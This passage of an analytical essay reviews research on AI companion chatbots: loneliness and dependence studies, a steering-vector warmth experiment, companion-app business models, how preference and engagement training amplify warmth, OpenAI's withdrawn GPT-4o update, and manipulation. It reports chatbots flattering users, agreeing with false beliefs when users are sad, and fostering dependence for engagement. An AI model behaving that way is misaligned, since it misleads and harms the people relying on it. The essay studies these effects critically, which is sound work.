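Of the three, reflection seems the best guide to what serves people by their own standards, but it is also the hardest to measure, and it can mislead. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees told family members that the AI was for business, to avoid their judgement. People who expect to be judged may disown something that helps them. Pang and colleagues told participants that they too belonged to the community, which encouraged frankness but may also have biased participants towards a favourable account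 of AI romance. None of these studies asked a representative sample of users what they endorse.

### When human company is scarce

Some users realistically have nobody but an AI to talk to at 2 a.m. Eight of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees mentioned, without being asked, that they were autistic or had ADHD, and many called this a key reason the relationship worked. Six reported past trauma. Chen and Hiniker cite earlier research in which disabled people saw Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as a companion that eased their loneliness. One of Eom and Renner's participants, after bad experiences with dating, valued a companion who was safe and present when there was nobody else. In the study of teenagers, one user could get support from a chatbot without waiting for permission or an appointment. These accounts help explain why people want such support, but whether it improves their lives over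 time is a separate question.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a wider shortage of empathy, because mental health services are understaffed and professional carers burn out. One objection is that governments should pay for more counsellors, home visits and places to meet, instead of leaving lonely people to companies that profit from them. The experiments give this objection some support, since many people will wait for a human if they can have one. A health service that can point to a cheap app may also face less political pressure to shorten its waiting list.

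The objection that people turn to AI companions because human care is scarce is a good reason to fund that care, but a poor reason to take companions away before it is available. Training counsellors takes years, and no service will listen to the same worry every night. Scarcity also doesn't explain all the demand, since some users are married and socially well connected. The objection is stronger against a company that defends every human-like feature by pointing to its loneliest customers, because a housebound person who wants someone to talk to at night may need only a patient listener.

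Some isolated people want romance. Illness, disability or stigma can keep a person from dating at all, and a companion that professes love may be the only romance available to them. Such a person uses the product for its human-like features, and public spending on care is unlikely to provide a substitute.

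## Whether users benefit from what they choose

To find out whether people benefit from AI companions, researchers have to measure how users are doing separately from how much they use the product. Repeat visits to a restaurant are fair evidence that customers enjoy the food, because people don't go back to a place they dislike, but some gamblers keep playing slot machines long after they have stopped enjoying it. One argument for leaving AI companions alone is that anyone who got nothing from one would stop using it, which assumes that companions are more like restaurants than slot machines.

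### Liking, wanting and dependence

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but Kirk and colleagues draw on addiction research in which a person pursues a drug or a bet more while enjoying it less. Milder versions are common, such as checking a phone all evening without much pleasure. Lena, the student with the nightly AI companion, would have been another example if she had kept opening the app after the long goodnights began to bore her.

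Attachment is a bond with a particular person or thing. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment that psychologists look for. They keep the companion close, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives, though the evidence for this last sign is the thinnest. People are attached to their sisters and dogs in the same way, so none of this is a disorder. In one study the review describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship.

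Emotional dependence means relying on an AI system for emotional needs in a way that continues without benefit or crowds out other sources of support. Someone who role-plays with AI characters for two hours a day, but stops without trouble before an exam, is a heavy user but not a dependent one. A widower who chats for ten minutes each morning and would miss it is fond of his companion. A woman who talks to hers for just 20 minutes a day, but can't calm down any other way and has stopped phoning her brother, is probably dependent on it.

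*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines overreliance as reliance that is compulsive, excludes other people or weakens users' ability to decide for themselves, and it records harm separately. The study covered 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5% (12 conversations). Repeatedly asking a chatbot for reassurance may therefore be weak evidence of harm by itself. But a transcript won't show most of the harm that happens away from the chat, such as a friendship that lapses.

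Checklists for addiction can blur the difference between comfort and dependence. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched 248,830 Reddit posts for accounts of AI companions and checked them for six signs of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, escalating use, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Use to change one's mood was a common sign with AI romantic partners (38%), but anyone who feels better after talking to a friend would show it too. Conflict with the rest of life is more worrying, and the study linked it more often to AI "coaches" (25%) and "guardians" (19%) than to romantic partners. The study inferred all this from posts and did not examine any users, but its results are a reason not to treat romance as the mark of dependence.

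### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran the most detailed experiment on liking and wanting. They studied the effects of varying how much relationship-seeking behaviour a chatbot shows. By this they mean human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, combined with behaviour that builds a bond, such as gradually confiding in the user.

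The researchers varied this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes how a language model replies. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, which change at each stage of the calculation until they determine the next word. To find the vector, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each pair answering the same message, with one reply relationship-seeking and the other reserved. They then searched for a single list that made relationship-seeking replies more likely when added partway through the calculation. Subtracting the list made reserved replies more likely, and adding only half of it produced a milder effect.

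Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but a user can undo them by asking it to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, chatbots with written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model hardly moved. Stability mattered because every participant had to keep the same version for a month.

The team randomly assigned the 2,028 British adults from its survey to one of five settings: the model's normal behaviour, two colder versions and two warmer ones. It also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

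Participants liked the moderately warm setting best. The warmest setting appealed to them less, perhaps because the chatbot professed more emotion than people expect from a machine. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from participants finding the cold versions more engaging over time, and the rest came from participants tiring of the warm ones. A developer who trains a model on first impressions would miss this change. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any point.

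Wanting followed a different pattern. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over (separation distress). These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warmer versions. They also rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warmer versions, but mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether. People who had used a warm version also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

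Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can miss something without craving it. Excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a deepening relationship should feel better understood over time, but their participants felt less understood each week. The decline was steeper with the warmer chatbots, although these still scored about 10 points higher on this measure over the whole month.

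Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warmth made no detectable difference to either. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average gain of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual unit for how widely people's scores vary), which is a tiny effect. The warm versions lifted people's mood a little more than the cold ones straight after a chat, but this advantage faded over the month.

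Participants who discussed their feelings with the chatbot every weekday ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. They were doing about as well as people who had only one session, so the conversations probably didn't harm them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the drawback was losing time they could have spent on other things.

### How many people the effect reaches

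The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

They regard the second group, people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, as showing signs of developing dependency. They estimated how much warmth contributes to this pattern by calculating a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who have to be exposed to a risk for one additional person to have the bad outcome. The calculation subtracts the share of unexposed people with the outcome from the share of exposed people with it, then divides 1 by the difference.

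The number needed to harm was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, or about 43 extra cases per 1,000 users. The odds that the researchers report imply a rise from roughly 21% of users to 25%, so most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would have shown it with a cold one too. The effect was larger for people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, the combination closest to real companionship. Compared with people who discussed policy with a cold chatbot, their number needed to harm was 11, or about 91 extra cases per 1,000 users, which corresponds to a rise from about 18% to 27%.

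"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The classification depends on the direction of the two trends, so it can include someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their Friday sadness rose slightly. No participant received a diagnosis. It would be wrong to predict 43,000 new cases of addiction if a company gave a million people a warmer chatbot.

The experiment has other limits. The model was Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 that was already far smaller than the leading systems when the study took place. The participants were paid members of the public who chose subjects from a menu and stopped after ten minutes. People who design their own companion and talk to it for an hour may become more attached, or benefit more. Everyone in the main study used a chatbot, so the lack of a health benefit from warmth doesn't show that companions in general are useless. And the researchers didn't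 randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single conversation, so comparisons between those two groups are weaker than comparisons between warm and cold chatbots.

Turning up the warmth dial also made the model more sycophantic. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers moved the dial from slightly below the coldest setting in the trial to slightly above the warmest. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore come from flattery.

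Flattery can create a similar conflict between what users choose and what benefits them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Yet when people could choose between response styles, a majority picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because it gave better advice.

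### Short-term relief from loneliness

Other experiments have found a clear benefit, at least for an hour or so. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes of one activity. Among the 54 who talked to an AI companion, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell by a similar amount among people who chatted with a stranger in the study, changed little among those who watched YouTube, and rose among those who did nothing.

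The team then had 314 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported their loneliness once a day. Right after chatting, companion users felt about 6 points less lonely than before the chat and, on average, about 5 points less lonely than the comparison group. But loneliness in the comparison group also fell over the week. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions as a form of care.

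After the first day, the relief from each chat stayed about the same, and De Freitas's later review describes it as acute rather than durable. But a person who is miserable at 11 p.m. and feels better by 11:15 has still benefited, even if the next night is just as bad.

Another of their experiments compared three chatbots that ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant reduced it by 2.1, while a program limited to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar did not reduce it. Participants also felt far more heard by Jessie, and this seemed to explain more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Warmth evidently helped, but the researchers had told the assistant to avoid personal interaction, so the experiment can't show whether a kind assistant without a name or persona would have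 done as well.

### Effects over weeks and months

A longer trial did not find the same benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days with either Replika or word games such as Wordle. By the end, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or the health of their social lives. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

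Participants who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. Their answers to a separate questionnaire about their social lives showed no such link. The participants may have noticed effects that the questionnaire didn't capture, or people who warm to a chatbot may be more inclined to credit it with benefits.

In a much larger trial, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but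 spending slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

In the trial's best-known finding, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher for emotional dependence, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the trial can't show whether that time caused the loneliness. Average dependence was also low a week into the trial, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

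The comparisons between voices don't support the idea that more human-like design is always worse. For the same amount of use, people with either voice scored lower for loneliness and dependence than people who typed, and the expressive voice did no worse than the neutral one. These advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. But people with the expressive voice used it for about six minutes a day, while those who typed did so for about four, so comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out any effect a voice has by keeping people talking longer.

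The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an actual companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Greater use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end. However, users who were strongly involved at the start tended to remain so, and those who were strongly involved a year later spent less time with people in person and reported lower wellbeing. The researchers regard this as evidence that companions displace human contact.

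The link is weak. Someone whose use at the start was one standard deviation above average would end up only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation lower in wellbeing through this route. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. The researchers also measured later use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first.

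In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for a single day. A browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. General wellbeing and mood didn't change.

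Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Getting things done was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they couldn't ask the chatbot. An assistant can apparently displace human contact by answering questions people used to ask each other, even if it says nothing affectionate, so removing its human-like features wouldn't restore those conversations.

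The experiment probably missed the most attached users, because participants had to agree to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week. They also knew what they were giving up, and may have made an effort to be sociable or expected to feel better without it.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are set side by side, because they compared different things.

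| Study | What the researchers compared | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A week of daily chats with daily questions alone | Do people feel less lonely just after a chat? |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks of Replika with word games | Does a companion do more for newcomers than another pastime? |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer with colder versions of one chatbot | Does warmth make a difference? |
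| Fang and colleagues | Voice with text, and personal with other topics | Does the form of the conversation matter? |
| Zhang and colleagues | More with less involved Character.AI users | Do committed users fare worse, for whatever reason? |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI with one day without it | What changes when established users stop? |

The results differ partly because of when loneliness was measured. Ratings taken just after a chat capture a momentary feeling, whereas questionnaires at the end of a month cover life in general. A painkiller can relieve a headache every evening for a month without making the next headache less likely, and a companion may work in a similar way. The small lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues found is consistent with this, since it came straight after the conversations and did not appear in the monthly measures.

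The measured benefit of a companion also depends on the comparison group. Using one compares well with doing nothing for 15 minutes, but not notably well with playing Wordle, and it may compare poorly with talking to a person. De Freitas's review describes a trial in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Doing nothing is the relevant comparison for someone who would realistically have no one else to talk to, but not for a teenager who would otherwise have gone to a friend's house.

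Self-selection, the tendency of particular kinds of people to end up in a study or a group, also distorts the results. Trials with new users include many people who would never have downloaded a companion and may be indifferent to it. Surveys of existing users leave out those who tried one and disliked it. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also differs from trials with newcomers in how long people had used AI. After a year or two with ChatGPT, people may have stopped asking colleagues for help, a change of habit that three weeks with a new app wouldn't produce. The drop in loneliness was larger among people who had had their accounts longer, but how many minutes they spent on AI each day made no difference.

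Reverse causation is the hardest problem for studies that compare heavy and light users. Suppose a man's marriage ends in the middle of a year-long study. He loses touch with the couple's friends, feels wretched, and starts talking to a Character.AI character every night. The second survey records more use, less company and lower wellbeing, as it would if the character had displaced his friends. But the divorce caused all three changes. Adjusting for his wellbeing a year earlier doesn't remove the problem, because he was happily married then. He may even have felt worse without the character.

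Random assignment removes self-selection, so the trials deserve more weight on cause and effect. They provide good evidence that companions bring short-term relief. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting health benefit from extra warmth over a month, while attachment grew. The evidence that companions make the average user lonelier is weaker, because most of it comes from people who chose how much to use them.

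### Different users, different outcomes

An average effect near zero in a sample of the general public can hide large gains for a few people, or gains for some and losses for others. For example, if a warm chatbot improved emotional health by half a standard deviation for one person in ten and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is about the largest increase consistent with the results of Kirk and colleagues.

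Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more people felt that it met their need for care and belonging, but general loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. People can evidently feel cared for by a chatbot and still be about as lonely as other users. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether the bond had made anyone less lonely.

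Sahandi and Banks cite an earlier classification that divides users into seven groups based on use, loneliness and problematic use. The groups include the "fulfilled dependent" and the "lonely moderate". If those labels are accurate, a rule that treats time spent as a sign of harm would flag some contented users and miss some unhappy ones.

Fang and colleagues found that participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier after the four weeks, and that those who had already used companion apps scored higher for dependence. The researchers treat these links as leads for further study because they didn't experimentally vary either characteristic. Previous users might have become dependent through their earlier apps, or they might have sought out those apps because they were already prone to dependence.

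Some of the possible benefits are also large for the people concerned. De Freitas's review cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. It also cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness-oriented companion reported better wellbeing than students without one. The survey relies on users' own accounts of what would otherwise have happened, and a wellness companion may differ a good deal from a romantic one. Both results are compatible with the finding that a month of extra warmth had no measurable benefit for the average British adult, because most people in that sample weren't in crisis and few had gone looking for a companion.

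## Why companies build for engagement

Some people do well with a companion and others don't, but a company can most easily see how much each person uses it. Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product, as its maker measures it. Engagement-driven design means choosing features or training a model to raise engagement, whether or not this serves the user. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, and the usual way of training chatbots can also raise engagement even if nobody plans it.

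### How companion apps make money

Some of the most detailed public figures come from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that runs the companion app Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye. In the draft prospectus for its stock market listing in Hong Kong, which took place in January 2026, MiniMax divided the two apps' revenue by source:

| Source | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $14.6 million (75%) | $11.2 million (60%) |
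| Subscriptions | $4.0 million (20%) | $6.6 million (35%) |
| In-app purchases | $0.9 million (5%) | $1.0 million (5%) |

Companies watch a different figure for each source of revenue. Advertisers pay when a user sees or clicks an ad, so advertising revenue depends on how often people open the app and how long they stay. HiWaifu, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, plays a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat. When the user closes the chat, the app suggests similar characters.

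A subscriber pays the same amount however much they chat, so the company watches how many users start paying and how many renew. Character.AI makes most of its money from subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's 2025 article *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It charges $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls. The investment research firm Sacra adds that subscribers get faster replies and priority at busy times, and that Character.AI has begun to sell advertising. For in-app purchases, where users buy credits to spend on virtual items, the important figure is how much each paying user spends.

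Long conversations aren't always profitable, because the company pays for the computing behind each reply. In 2024, MiniMax's consumer products cost 8% more to provide than they earned. Talkie and Xingye brought in about 90% of the revenue from those products.

Suppose Adam, the companion Lena talked to for 50 minutes a night, is part of an app funded by advertising. The long goodnights that kept her awake then earn the company money by giving it more time to show her ads. If the app charges a flat monthly fee instead, those goodnights only add to the company's costs, and it could let her go to bed earlier as long as she renews. But if she renews because she is attached to Adam, the company still has a reason to keep her attached.

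Keeping users also matters because attracting new ones is expensive. MiniMax spent $85 million on promotion in 2024, nearly three times its total revenue. It has since cut this spending and relied more on users who arrive without advertising.

Investors also care about the size and loyalty of the audience because they are paying for future revenue. In mid-2025, Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and revenue of roughly $30 million a year, or $1.50 per user. If all of that revenue had come from full-price subscriptions, about 250,000 people, just over 1% of users, would have been paying. Yet PYMNTS discussed a possible valuation of $1 billion, or $50 per user. That price makes sense only if many users stay and the company later earns far more from them.

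Companion apps fell from 64% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 to 35% in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives total revenue of $79 million for the full year. In the first half of 2026, revenue from its consumer products doubled to $42.6 million, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company credits this partly to "higher user engagement", but the total includes a popular video generator, so it doesn't show how much the companion apps grew.

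### How training can favour warmth without anyone planning it

Companies deliberately give their chatbots some warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites published documents in which OpenAI asks for "empathetic" and "engaging" models and Anthropic for a "warm relationship" with users. But preference training can make a chatbot much warmer than anyone asked for, as a simplified example shows.

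Suppose a user writes, "I didn't get the job." The model might reply, "That's disappointing. Shall we look at your next application?" or "Oh no, I was so hoping you'd get it! Shall we look at your next application?" Both replies offer the same help. Say the company shows them to a large group of raters, and 60% prefer the second, warmer one.

Raters can't judge every reply the chatbot will ever write, so the company trains a reward model, a separate program that gives any reply a score meant to predict people's preferences. In the standard version, the difference between two scores (the gap) determines how likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring reply:

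probability of preferring the warmer reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The number e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the gap is zero, the formula gives 50%. If the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, it gives 60%, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. If it did only this, the chatbot might end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The company therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the original model. A number called the penalty weight sets how strong this penalty is. At the best possible balance between score and penalty, the odds of the warmer reply are:

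new odds = old odds × e^(gap / penalty weight)

If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, the old odds were 1 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap divided by the weight is about 4.055, and e raised to that power is about 58. The new odds are therefore about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the warmer reply more than 98% of the time.

The chatbot would almost always give the warmer reply, even though 40% of the raters preferred the plainer one. With a penalty weight of 1, it would give the warmer reply 60% of the time, matching the raters. With a weight of 0.1, even a 55% majority would make the warmer reply about seven times as likely as the plainer one. A weight of 0.1 is realistic, since Kirk and colleagues used it for a similar penalty when they trained the steering vector for their experiment.

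In actual training, companies combine several scores, usually stop before reaching the theoretical optimum, and can add a score that penalises claims of feeling. The result also depends on how often the original model wrote the warmer reply. If it did so only once in a hundred times, the same calculation would raise that reply's share to about 37%.

The raters in this example also saw each reply only once. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warmth became less appealing over the month, so training on such ratings rewards warmth more than regular users' ratings would.

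### Training on what keeps people talking

A company can also train its chatbot on customers' behaviour instead of raters' judgements. Chai Research, whose app offers characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, did this by turning ordinary conversations into training data, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. In the simplest version, the researchers labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent another message and as unengaging if the conversation stopped there.

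They trained a reward model on millions of these examples. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot itself, a small model tuned on novels and other literature, stayed the same.

The researchers tested this on Chai's customers, some of whom got the original chatbot while others got the version with a reward model. They measured conversation length as the average number of messages a user sent per session. They also measured 30-day retention, the share of new users who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. One test compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different:

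| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Retention was higher when the training also rewarded replies that users were satisfied enough to keep rather than replace. A company that wants loyal customers may therefore do better not to maximise chat length alone.

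The paper's summary links conversations up to 70% longer with a retention gain of more than 30%, but conversations were only about 17% longer in the test that produced this retention gain. The largest effects also required a lot of data, with each tenfold increase in training examples adding about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. This gives companies a reason to collect conversations even from people who never pay.

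Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer and return more often when they enjoy the conversation. That is often true, but people can also want to keep talking without enjoying it, and none of the measures could be used to distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones. The researchers also didn't report whether the selected replies were warmer. Their experiments show that a company can train a chatbot for engagement cheaply and successfully, but not which traits make it engaging. Some of these traits have nothing to do with personality, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

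### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI provided the best-documented case of training that made a popular chatbot more sycophantic by accident. It involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT and a commercial success from the start. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites an estimate that ChatGPT's revenue from mobile apps rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model in May 2024. (GPT-4o had new abilities as well as a friendly manner, so the jump doesn't show that people were paying for warmth.)

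On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, which cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had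 each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Automated evaluations before the update's release generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and appeared to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later said this was "the wrong call".

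This is OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. Still, the episode closely resembles the simplified example above. Users rewarded replies they liked, training amplified that preference, and testing whether people liked the result couldn't reveal the problem. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

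### Warmer models from 2023 to 2025

Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and other developers. Another language model scored the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

In one experiment, participants liked a moderately warm setting of the test model best. By 2025, the typical model was a little more than halfway between the test model's normal behaviour and that setting. If companies simply follow users' ratings, chatbots could become warmer still.

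The trend alone doesn't show what caused it. Preference training may explain part of it, but developers also deliberately gave their models more personality. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the researchers designed the prompts to bring out relationship-seeking behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Warmth can make a model less reliable

Companies that make a chatbot warmer may also make it wrong more often. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models, from a small open one to GPT-4o, on several thousand chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then asked the original and warmer models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

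The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warmer one sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the loss of accuracy. Training the models on cold, concise replies caused no comparable loss, so the training process was probably not the cause. The warmer models wrote shorter answers, but this accounted for little of the difference in accuracy. Most of the warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

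Companion users are especially exposed to this trade-off because they often turn to a companion when they are sad. But the trade-off may be avoidable. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They also note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. But many small companion companies probably use methods much like the study's.

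### What holds companies back

Users' dislike of excessive warmth gives companies a reason to limit it, but does little to protect users from dependence. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship in future peaked at the same moderately warm setting that participants liked best. A company that avoided off-putting levels of warmth could therefore end up with the version users become most attached to.

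Legal liability is a stronger deterrent. Families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young users, and companies have changed their safeguards in response. Character.AI earns $1.50 in revenue per user per year, so a single large settlement could cancel out its revenue from a great many users. But lawsuits are most likely after a visible catastrophe, and unlikely when a companion gradually replaces a few friendships.

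Reputation matters most to companies with other products to protect. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, partly because of user feedback. A little-known developer with one companion app has less to lose, and it can release the same product under another name if the first becomes a liability.

Some companies have also set limits on emotional reliance. OpenAI presented GPT-5's reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with its predecessor GPT-4o, as an improvement. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. It had once restored GPT-4o after users protested, but it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu recounts that some users objected to these changes. OpenAI was evidently willing to displease some of its most committed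 customers. Character.AI similarly accepted that it would displease users when it stopped offering open-ended chats to minors.

In 2025, the large companies took different positions on erotic content for adults. In July, xAI gave Grok a flirtatious animated character called Ani. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company missed that date. Also in October, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, ruled out such a service. Meta's characters could engage in romantic role-play with adults, while Character.AI prohibited pornographic content.

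Rauh and colleagues found that erotic content was common in the popular companion apps they examined, so users who want it have plenty of alternatives. Voluntary limits are weak wherever customers can easily switch, because a company that makes its chatbot more reserved may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. A law could apply to both companies.

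## When emotional appeal becomes manipulation

A law against manipulative companions can't treat every appeal to emotion as manipulation if it is to allow the warmth that users want. Manipulating people means influencing a decision by subverting their judgement, so that the decision is no longer fully their own. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer take this definition from philosophy in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021). They distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgement, and from coercion, which uses force or threats.

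Persuasion can be both honest and emotional. A friend who says "You look exhausted, go home" appeals to feelings, but the reason is true and the listener can weigh it. A kind remark isn't manipulative either, because it leaves people as free to go as they were before. Nor is a product manipulative just because it is attractive. A gripping novel keeps readers up late, but they know what they are getting and can stop reading without feeling that they have hurt anyone.

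Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Some hold that an influence is manipulative only if people don't notice how it works, while others include open pressure, such as an incentive too strong to resist. A companion that begs its user to stay applies open pressure, which counts as manipulation only on the wider view.

### What has to be shown

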